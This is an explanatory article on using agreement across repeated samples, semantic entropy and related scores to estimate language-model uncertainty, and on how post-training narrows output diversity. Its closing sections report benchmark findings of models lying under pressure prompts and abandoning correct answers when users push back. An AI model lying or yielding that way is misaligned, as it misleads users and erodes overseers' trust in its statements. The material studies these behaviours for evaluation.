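# Agreement across repeated samples as a measure of language model uncertainty, and how fine-tuning affects it

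## What repeated sampling shows, and what fine-tuning changes

Agreement across repeated samples is an estimate of how sure a language model is of an answer. A researcher asks the model the same question several times, say ten, and calculates agreement as the share of replies that give the most common answer. If nine of ten replies name Canberra, agreement is 90%; if the replies name five cities twice each, it is 20%. The method requires no answer key or access to the model's internals, so researchers can use it on questions whose answers nobody has checked. They use it mainly to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, and sometimes as evidence about whether a model is honest.

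Agreement is hard to interpret because it depends on how developers trained the model as well as on what the model has learned. Nearly all models in use have had further training after the first stage, called post-training, which tends to make a model's answers to the same question more alike whether or not they become more accurate.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because each token is drawn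 at random, two runs on the same prompt can differ at any point, and an early difference can change the rest of the reply.

The main control over this randomness is the temperature, $T$. It divides the logits before the softmax, so that the probability of token $v$ with logit $z_v$ becomes

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}.$$

Sampling at $T=1$ uses the probabilities as the model learned them. Lower temperatures sharpen them and higher ones flatten them. As $T$ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) uses an equivalent form that is easier to calculate by hand, raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose a question has three one-token answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At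 $T=0.5$ these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at $T=2$ they become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore raises the expected share of the top answer from 60% to 78% without changing what the model has learned.

Many systems also cut off the unlikely tail of the distribution before they draw a token. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus (or top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that this is meant to avoid the degenerate text that comes from occasionally drawing a very improbable token. As a side effect, rare answers drop out of the sample.

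Replies can vary even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from September 2025, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines ran a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different replies. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding errors, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. When the engineers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 replies were identical. Some variation between replies therefore comes from how the computation is run and provides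 almost no information about what the model has learned.

### From variation to doubt

Agreement scores assume that a model should keep giving the same answer when it knows the answer and vary when it is guessing. "Knows" is shorthand for training having put most of the probability on one answer, so that most samples return it. If the probability is spread over several plausible answers, the samples will vary.

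Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and given the same instructions each time, a model sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that a different random seed would have produced a different claim.

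In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) drew ten answers per question from OPT, a 30-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned for the task, and grouped the answers by meaning. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model gave an average of 3.89 distinct answers to questions it got wrong and 1.89 to questions it got right. The gap was smaller on CoQA, where each question comes with a supporting passage, with averages of 1.77 for wrong answers and 1.27 for right ones. Semantic entropy, a score that measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings, also relies on this grouping.

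Agreement rates depend on the sampling temperature as well as the model. Kuhn and colleagues found that their score best separated right answers from wrong ones at a temperature of 0.5, because higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. Agreement rates measured at these two temperatures are not directly comparable.

Scattered answers are decent evidence that a model is uncertain, but consistent answers are weaker evidence that it knows the answer, because a model that has absorbed a common misconception will repeat it as consistently as a fact. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors because their method cannot detect them. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that the more competent a model is, the better the consistency of its output on a question predicts whether it will answer correctly.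 If so, agreement from a weak model deserves less trust than the same level of agreement from a strong one.

A cheaper alternative to repeated sampling is token entropy, which reads uncertainty off the probabilities behind a single answer. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For an answer of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, with $s_{<i}$ standing for the tokens before position $i$, token entropy is

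$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_{v} p(v\mid x, s_{<i})\,\ln p(v\mid x, s_{<i})\right).$$

The part in brackets is the entropy at one position, and the outer sum averages it over the answer. A position where two tokens are equally likely, at 50% each, has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, while one split 99% to 1% has an entropy of about 0.06. The measure takes one run instead of ten, but it requires the model's probabilities, which commercial providers do not always release.

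Average token entropy also measures something slightly different from doubt about the answer. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a model split between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain only about wording, but its token probabilities are still spread out. Averaging can also understate uncertainty. If a twenty-token sentence contains a choice between two equally likely dates and no other uncertainty, its token entropy is only about 0.035, even though the date is all the reader wanted to know.

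### The stages of training

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token of existing text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the main training stage of their fully open model family. A base model reproduces the range of things people write, including errors. It often continues a question with more questions, because web pages do that too.

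Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on example answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it for InstructGPT, an early and influential case, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to write good replies and trained GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. Today, other models often write the examples.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgments of which answer is better. In the InstructGPT procedure, people ranked several answers to the same prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then adjusted the language model so that its answers earned a higher predicted reward. The usual objective has a brake built in:

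$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. Loss of diversity was therefore a known hazard of the method before uncertainty researchers encountered it.

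Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same paper introduced, learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named in *Tülu 3* (2024), replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check. A maths answer earns a reward if it matches the known solution, and a program earns one if it passes its tests. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model was confident or lucky.

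Developers commonly run these stages in sequence. The "Think" and "Instruct" versions of Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, while the RL-Zero version went straight from the base model to RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues released the model at every stage, so other researchers can see how its answers change from one stage to the next.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if its numbers mean what they appear to mean: among all the questions on which the model shows 70% confidence, it should be right on 70%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, apply this test to repeated sampling. Their confidence is the probability of the most common answer, estimated from samples at temperature 1, and their accuracy is whether that most common answer is correct. A model that shows 70%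 confidence on a group of questions and gets 60% of them right is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Over a whole set of questions, overconfidence is the mean agreement minus the accuracy. (An overconfidence of zero does not guarantee calibration, since too much confidence on some questions can cancel too little on others.)

A confidence score should also rank answers well, giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, whatever the exact values. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that, given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, the score marks the wrong one as more uncertain, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

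The two can come apart completely. Imagine three models that each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| | Agreement on the 7 right answers | Agreement on the 3 wrong answers | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Model B | 100% | 90% | 27 points | 1.0 |
| Model C | 100% | 100% | 30 points | 0.5 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its scores don't help find the errors. Model B is badly overconfident, but anyone who notices that 90% is a low score for this model can find all three mistakes. Given some questions with known answers, one can also fix its calibration by relabelling 90% as a much lower confidence, without changing the order of its scores. Relabelling can't distinguish between Model C's answers, because they all have the same score.

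### Six of ten, then ten of ten

Suppose a researcher asks a base model ten times for the year of some event. Six replies give the same year, and the other four give various other years. After post-training, all ten replies give the year that previously came up six times. The model may have learned the answer, or it may only have stopped giving the alternatives, much as it would have done at a lower temperature.

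The ten replies alone can't show whether post-training taught the model the answer or only removed the alternatives, but testing it on questions with known answers can help. Suppose the base model showed 60% agreement on each of 100 such questions and was calibrated, so its most common answer was right on 60 of them. After post-training, agreement is close to 100%. If post-training taught the model the answers, accuracy should also be close to 100%. If it only removed the alternatives, the most common answers are the same as before and 60 of them are right, so overconfidence has risen from zero to about 40 percentage points. On the other 40 questions, the replies used to vary, which was a sign that the most common answer might be wrong, but now they nearly all agree.

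Many benchmarks score only one reply per question, so they could easily miss this. Before post-training, the model gave its most common answer about six times in ten, and that answer was right on 60 of the 100 questions. A single reply per question would therefore be right on about 36 questions through the common answer, plus at most 16 more where the right answer was among the minority replies. After post-training, it would be right on 60. The benchmark would show a gain of at least 8 points, even though the model's best guess had not changed on any question. The gain is real for a user who asks only once, but it comes from the model giving its best guess more regularly.

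It is not obvious that developers should want the old variety back. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want the model to be aware of it, but certainly does not want the model to assert it in half of its replies. Preference training is therefore meant to cause some narrowing, and part of the lost variety is error. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that Olmo 3's output was less varied after post-training. They divide the loss into wrong answers that dropped out and a narrowing among the correct ones, in proportions that differ from task to task.

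## How agreement is turned into a score

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times what year the Titanic sank. Seven replies give 1912, which is correct, two give 1913, and one gives 1911. Methods for turning these replies into a score differ in whether they use only the most common answer or the full distribution of answers, and in how they decide that two replies give the same answer.

### Counting votes

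The simplest score is agreement, which is 0.7 here. It comes from a method for choosing answers, not for measuring doubt. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, wanted models to do better at maths and common-sense questions. They showed each model a few worked solutions, so that it would write out its reasoning, and drew 40 solutions per question at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7. A program then extracted the final answer $a_i$ from each solution (for arithmetic, the first number after the words "The answer is") and chose the answer with the most votes:

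$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

Only the final answers are compared, so two solutions that reach 18 by different reasoning agree. The agreement score is the share of sampled solutions that give the most common answer. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning end at the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, choosing the most common answer raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

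Wang and colleagues also tested a vote in which likelier solutions counted for more. When they weighted each solution by its raw probability, accuracy on GSM8K was only 59.9%. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long solution gets far less weight than a short one, even if it is correct. Adjusting for length raised accuracy to 74.1%, almost the same as the plain vote, because the solutions then had roughly equal weights. They took this as a sign that the model's probabilities did not distinguish well between right and wrong solutions.

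Agreement stays the same however the replies that differ from the most common answer are divided among other answers. An alternative score that takes this into account is the chance that two replies picked at random from the ten match. Ten replies make 45 pairs. The seven replies of 1912 make 21 matching pairs and the two replies of 1913 make one more, so the chance is 22/45, or about 0.49. Entropy, the measure of spread from the previous section, also uses the whole distribution.

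| How the ten replies divide | Agreement | Chance that two replies match | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| All different | 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 |

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. None of these scores uses the right answer, so the top row is the same whether all ten replies give 1912 or all ten give 1913.

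Agreement, measured as the share of replies that give the most common answer, is too high on average when there are only a few replies. If a model is equally likely to give any of five answers, each answer has a true share of 20%. But two replies match a fifth of the time, for an agreement of 100%, and differ the rest of the time, for an agreement of 50%, so the average is 60%. The share of matching pairs doesn't have this bias, and in this example it averages 20% for any sample of two or more replies.

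### Entropy over meanings

Counting votes requires answers that a program can compare directly. Wang and colleagues note that their method applies only to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but could extend to free text if there were a good test of whether two replies agree. Semantic entropy uses such a test. To calculate it, Kuhn and colleagues sample several replies, sort them into clusters by meaning, and compute the entropy over the clusters.

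One reply entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and the method treats two replies as having the same meaning if each entails the other. The first reply starts a cluster. The program compares each later reply with the first member of every existing cluster, adds it to a cluster if the two entail each other, and starts a new cluster if it matches none. A smaller language model called DeBERTa, fine-tuned to classify pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, makes the comparisons. The program puts the question before each reply because a reply like "1912" doesn't state anything on its own. If the question is when the ship sank, "1912" and "The ship sank in 1912" then entail each other.

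The entropy itself comes in two forms. The counted form uses the share of replies in each cluster. With $n_c$ replies out of $n$ in cluster $c$,

$$H_{\text{counted}} = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{n}\,\ln\frac{n_c}{n}.$$

For the Titanic replies, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80 nats. That is the entropy of a choice among $e^{0.80} \approx 2.2$ equally likely answers.

The weighted form replaces the shares with the model's own probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of all the wordings in a cluster and computes the entropy of the totals:

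$$H_{\text{weighted}} = -\sum_{c} p(c\mid x)\,\ln p(c\mid x), \qquad p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c} p(s\mid x).$$

Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Grouping the two Paris answers into one cluster, with a total probability of 0.9, lowers it to 0.33.

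Suppose the model's true probabilities for 1912, 1913 and 1911 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each year has only one wording. The weighted entropy is then 0.90, but the counted entropy is 0.80 because 1912 happened to come up seven times instead of six. In practice, the sampled wordings cover only part of the total probability, so Farquhar and colleagues rescale the cluster probabilities to add up to one.

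Papers that report "semantic entropy" have computed different quantities. The estimator in Kuhn and colleagues' paper averages $-\ln p(c\mid x)$ over the distinct clusters found, counting each once, which gives 1.34 for the Titanic probabilities instead of 0.90. They describe it as unbiased, but that would require clusters to enter the average in proportion to their probability.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the counted shares with the rescaled probabilities for five models on four sets of questions. For every model and question set, moving an average of about 5% of the probability or less between clusters would have made the two distributions identical. The counted form needs only the text of the replies, but the weighted form worked better when a small sample happened to include a very rare answer,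 because it gives that answer its low probability instead of the one-tenth share that counting gives it in a sample of ten.

Answer length affects the weighted form, as it did the weighted vote, because longer texts have lower probabilities. They therefore tend to add to the entropy. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this correction amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false. For ordinary entropy, the correction made a large difference on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are a few words long.

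### When two replies count as the same

Suppose one of the seven correct replies is "April 1912". It entails "1912", but "1912" does not entail "April 1912", so the two-way rule puts it in a cluster of its own. The replies now divide 6, 2, 1, 1. Agreement drops from 0.7 to 0.6 and entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.09, although seven of the ten replies still give the year as 1912. A looser rule, under which two replies match unless they contradict each other, would put "April 1912" and "1912" in the same cluster. But it would also match a vague reply such as "early in the twentieth century" with any of the three years.

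The order of the replies can also change the clusters. If DeBERTa matches reply A with B and B with C, but not A with C, then starting from B puts all three in one cluster, while starting from A leaves C on its own. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but report that it was rarely a problem because most matches were clear-cut. When they checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand, DeBERTa was right on 92.7% of the TriviaQA pairs and about 95% of the CoQA pairs.

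Agreement is harder to score on open-ended questions. McCabe and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo to generate questions with more than one right answer, such as a request to name a continent. A person removed duplicates and questions with only one right answer, leaving 131, then sorted 100 GPT-4o-mini replies to each question into clusters. When the person put every reply to a question in one cluster, their entailment classifier still separated about 11% of the pairs, which raised the entropy above zero. Grouping replies by the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) matched the person's judgment on 60% to 80% of pairs, depending on the method and its cut-off. Varied replies to such questions also need not mean the model is uncertain, since a model that names a different continent each time may know all seven.

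Temperature affects entropy as well as agreement. For the Titanic probabilities, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59, and raising it to 2 increases the entropy to 1.04. High temperatures also make the clustering less reliable. Kuhn and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1.5, many replies on CoQA were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the classifier was right on only 61 of the 100 comparisons they checked. Switching from ordinary sampling to multinomial beam search, which concentrates on likely sequences, roughly halved the diversity of the answers. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same temperature, sampling method and matching rule.

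### Checking a long answer sentence by sentence

Clustering whole replies works poorly when the replies are long. Two biographies of the same person might agree on nine facts and differ on a tenth, and two-way entailment would put them in separate clusters. If each of ten biographies contains a detail the others lack, they form ten clusters, the entropy is at its maximum of 2.30, and the score doesn't show which facts are in doubt.

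Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, check one sentence at a time. They generate a main answer at temperature 0, then 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, and score each sentence of the main answer by how well the other 20 support it. A score near 0 means that the samples back the sentence, and a score near 1 means that it is probably invented. They tried five ways of measuring support:

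- *Prompting.* A language model reads one sampled answer and the sentence, and replies Yes or No to the question of whether the answer supports it. Yes counts as 0, No as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average over the samples.
- *Entailment.* A classifier like the one in semantic entropy gives the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence, $e^{z_c}/(e^{z_e}+e^{z_c})$, where $z_c$ and $z_e$ are its logits for contradiction and entailment. The score is again the average.
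- *Question answering.* One model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, and another answers them twice, from the main answer and from a sample. The score rises with the share of samples that lead to a different choice.
- *Similarity.* For each sample, a program finds the sentence most similar to the one in question, using BERTScore, a measure that compares texts through their embeddings. The score is 1 minus the average of these best similarities.
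- *Word counts.* A simple statistical model, trained only on the main answer and the samples, estimates how probable each word of the sentence is. Sentences with improbable words get high scores, and this score has no upper limit.

In the Titanic case, suppose the main answer contains the sentence "The ship sank in 1912" and the ten replies are the samples. The prompting score is 0.3, because three of the ten do not support the sentence. If the main answer had said 1913, the score would be 0.8. SelfCheckGPT thus scores a particular claim, while agreement and semantic entropy apply to the question as a whole.

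The five variants treat omissions differently. If a sentence names the ship's baker and none of the 20 samples mention him, the prompting method counts every sample as failing to support the sentence and gives it the maximum score, even if the name is right. The entailment variant drops the classifier's neutral category and compares only entailment with contradiction, so an omission need not count fully against the sentence. The stricter treatment may be preferable for a reader who wants to know what to double-check, but it penalises true details that the model rarely includes.

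Checking every sentence takes a lot of computation. Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3 wrote, containing 1,908 sentences. Comparing each sentence with 20 samples takes about 38,000 judgments, on top of generating the samples. The prompting method also needs a capable model to make those judgments, since smaller models such as LLaMA could not do the task.

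Answer length is still a confounder with this approach, because longer answers offer more opportunities for both error and variation. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) therefore included the number of tokens as a baseline when they compared 46 uncertainty scores in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They found that the link between the scores and hallucination was often weak. If a score predicts hallucination no better than a token count does, it may mostly be measuring length.

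### Combining agreement with token probability

*CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) combines agreement across samples with the probability the model assigned to the answer it gave. Agreement doesn't take that probability into account, and the probability of a single answer doesn't show whether the model would say something else next time. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues argue that earlier combinations, including the weighted form of semantic entropy, have two problems. First, a model can assign very different probabilities to answers that mean the same thing, so adding them up adds noise. Second, averaging over all the samples measures uncertainty about the question, but a user sees only one answer and wants to know how uncertain the model is about it.

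CoCoA therefore starts from the answer shown to the user, $y_*$, and multiplies two quantities:

$$u_{\text{CoCoA}} = u_{\text{info}}(y_*) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - g(y_*, y_i)\big).$$

The term $u_{\text{info}}$ is an uncertainty score computed from the answer's own token probabilities. It can be $-\ln p(y_*\mid x)$, its length-adjusted version, or the token entropy from the previous section. The other factor is the answer's average dissimilarity to the $M$ samples. The similarity $g$ ranges from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for texts with the same meaning.

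If the model shows 1912, which has a probability of 0.6, then $u_{\text{info}}$ is 0.51. Seven samples match it and three do not, so the average dissimilarity is 0.3 and the product is 0.15. If the model shows 1913, which has a probability of 0.3, then $u_{\text{info}}$ is 1.20, the average dissimilarity is 0.8, and the product is 0.96. These figures assume that $g$ is 0 for any two different years. Vashurin and colleagues used a network trained to rate the general similarity of sentences, which may rate two sentences that differ in a single digit as quite similar. That would lower the average dissimilarity when samples disagree about the year, which is the kind of error that matters here.

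Multiplying also discards information when all the samples are identical to the answer shown, because the dissimilarity is 0 and so the product is 0 whatever the token probabilities are. A model that gave 1912 ten times with a probability of 0.99 each time gets the same score as one that gave it ten times with a probability of 0.75. Adding the two terms would preserve the difference. Vashurin and colleagues tried addition and found multiplication more reliable across their tasks, but they tested only base models, whose samples vary more. On a post-trained model that repeats itself, CoCoA could lose the information in the token probabilities on the very questions where agreement doesn't help. Small differences in wording would reduce this problem, since the similarity would then be slightly below 1.

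### What ten samples miss

Counted entropy from a small sample is too low on average. With one reply it is always 0, and with two it can't exceed 0.69. An answer missing from the sample adds nothing to the sum, and an answer with a probability of 10% is missing from a sample of ten replies about 35% of the time. For the Titanic probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.90, but the counted entropy of ten replies averages 0.78.

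The shortfall grows with the number of possible meanings. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose second most common answer is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely as the first, and so on. If the model has more than four possible answers, we should expect at least one to be missing from ten samples.

They borrow a remedy from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to have caught. If many species turned up only once, others probably remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimate puts this into a formula. With $k$ meanings observed among $n$ replies, of which $f_1$ meanings occurred exactly once, the estimated total is

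$$\widehat{|S|} = \frac{k\,n}{n-f_1}.$$

In the Titanic example, $k$ is 3, $n$ is 10 and $f_1$ is 1, which gives 3.33 meanings. The formula leaves the count at $k$ if no meaning occurred exactly once, and it is undefined if every reply has a different meaning. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second count that does not require sorting the replies into separate clusters. They treat the replies as points in a network, weight the links by the entailment classifier's probabilities, and estimate the number of groups from the network's eigenvalues. Their hybrid estimate, which they call the semantic alphabet size, is the larger of the two counts, or the network count alone if every reply has a different meaning.

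To correct the entropy, they scale down each observed share $\hat{p}_c$ to leave room for unseen meanings, $q_c = \hat{p}_c \times k/\widehat{|S|}$, and then give extra weight to meanings that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{c} \frac{q_c \ln q_c}{1-(1-q_c)^n}.$$

The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability $q_c$ appears at least once in $n$ replies. With an estimated 3.33 meanings, the Titanic shares become 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09, and the corrected entropy is 1.00. This overestimates the true value of 0.90 by about as much as the uncorrected 0.80 underestimated it, because the correction allows for a fourth answer that doesn't exist in this case.

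The correction does help over many questions. Because nobody knows the true entropy of a real model's answers, McCabe and colleagues used the weighted entropy of 100 replies as a stand-in. The corrected estimate from ten replies had the smallest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On biomedical questions with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. It fell only from 0.09 to 0.06 where Gemma 3, a Google model, gave few different answers. The correction overshot badly on three questions where a very rare answer appeared among the first ten replies. A clustering rule that wrongly splits matching replies also inflates entropy, which may hide the shortfall.

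The correction does little when all the replies agree. If all ten fall into one cluster, no meaning has occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate stays at one meaning with an entropy of 0. The network count can still exceed one if the classifier was less confident about some of the matches. But a model can be quite uncertain and still give ten matching replies. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time produces ten identical replies in about 35% of trials, and one that gives it 74% of the time does so in about 5%. A researcher has to draw more samples or look at the probabilities to distinguish such models from one that never varies.

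### What more samples achieve

Liu (2025) proved in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* that, as the number of replies grows, one version of semantic entropy approaches the true entropy of the distribution the replies came from. In this version, a language model judges whether each pair of replies is equivalent, and spectral clustering then groups the replies using all the judgments together. The result holds even if the judging model makes mistakes, provided it is more likely to call two replies equivalent when they are than when they are not. Kuhn and colleagues' procedure is less protected against such mistakes because a single comparison can decide which group a reply joins.

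The remaining error comes from clustering and from sampling. The clustering error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, because $n$ replies provide $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to learn from. The sampling error, which depends on which replies happened to be drawn, shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Sampling error therefore dominates in large samples, and halving the error takes about four times as many replies. The proof allows the number of meanings to grow with the number of replies, but only more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. It also assumes that the number of clusters is known, which in practice a researcher would have to estimate.

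In simulations, Liu compared how often a judging model called two texts equivalent when they were and when they were not. When the gap between these two rates was above about 40 percentage points, the entropy estimates were usually close to the truth. Below that threshold, which the theory does not predict, they were usually far off. The gap was 80 points for GPT-3.5 but only 17 for Llama 3.2, which identified few of the equivalent pairs. The entropy estimates made with Llama 3.2 had average errors of 0.26 to 0.49 nats.

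## Agreement as a measure of honesty

The scores described so far estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Some researchers also count consistency as part of honesty, which is different from correctness. Honesty depends on whether a model's statement matches what it would say without pressure from the prompt to answer differently. A model that says the Titanic sank in 1913, whatever the context, may be honest but mistaken. If it says 1912 when asked plainly but 1913 to a user who would prefer that year, it is dishonest, even if all ten sampled replies to that user agree.

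### What the consistency tests vary

In *BEHONEST*, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) divide honesty into three parts: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, not deceiving, and consistency. They include consistency because they think an honest model should keep its answers when irrelevant conditions change. Their four consistency tests therefore change something between answers instead of rerunning an identical prompt. They ran the tests on nine models.

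| What changes | Score | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing, punctuation or capitals in the prompt | Gap between highest and lowest accuracy over five formats | 2.1 points (GPT-4o) | 6.5 points (Llama 2 13B) |
| Worked examples reordered so that the right option is always (A) | Share of accuracy lost | 7.7% (GPT-4o) | 82.1% (Llama 2 7B) |
| A follow-up asks whether the model's own answer is reasonable | Share of answers it endorses | 94.4% (Llama 3 70B) | 44.4% (Qwen1.5 14B) |
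| The user doubts the answer and suggests a wrong one | Share of answers it keeps | 94.2% (GPT-4o) | 33.6% (Llama 3 70B) |

Llama 3 70B came first on one test and last on another, so the tests don't seem to measure a single trait. They can also miss inconsistency. If a model gets only one half of the questions right in one format and only the other half right in another, it has the same accuracy in both, even though its answer to every question changed. The last test can also penalise a good change, because it counts a model that keeps a wrong answer as consistent. Chern and colleagues found cases where a user's doubt led a model to correct itself.

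Chern and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistency may come from inability rather than dishonesty, and that their benchmark doesn't separate the two. They sample several answers to the same question only in the part on self-knowledge, to estimate which questions a model can answer correctly.

### Belief and statement

Calling a statement a lie requires some evidence of what the model believes, and agreement among its statements doesn't provide it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) therefore uses separate prompts to elicit the model's statements and its beliefs. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example in a press statement.

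To find its belief, the model is asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, it is also asked two indirect questions about related details. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model converts each reply into a definite position on the fact, where there is one, and a program compares the positions. A statement under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. Evasive replies don't, and neither do replies from a model that shows no consistent belief. The true answer is used only to score the accuracy of the belief separately.

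Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic verdict in 86.4% of cases. They also followed GPT-4o's replies with a prompt that was meant to remove the pressure and asked whether the reply had been truthful. Its answers matched the verdict 83.6% of the time.

On a single run of each pressure prompt, lying rates ranged from 13.1% for Llama 3.2 1B to 63.0% for Grok 2. Every model gave an explicitly honest answer on fewer than half of the examples. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates don't describe current systems. Models trained with more computation were more accurate but lied more often. This is partly because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict, but the relationship remained, though weaker, when Ren and colleagues excluded examples where the model had no consistent belief.

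The belief check relies on agreement between answers, so a loss of diversity could affect it. Suppose a model answers yes to a neutral question 60% of the time and no otherwise. Three answers would all match only 28% of the time, so the model would usually fail the check. If post-training makes it always answer yes, it will pass every time, even if it has learned nothing new. A no under pressure would then count as a lie, whereas before post-training it would usually have counted as a case without a belief. The indirect questions offer some protection, because a repeated guess may not fit the related details. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the checks more often and took this as support for treating beliefs as real objects of study. Less varied output could also contribute to this result.

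### Ten runs of the same pressure prompt

Ren and colleagues also report a stricter score, Lying@10. They run each pressure prompt ten times and count the model as lying on that prompt if it lies in any run. This is repeated sampling in the usual sense, and a loss of diversity across runs can make a model look more honest than it is.

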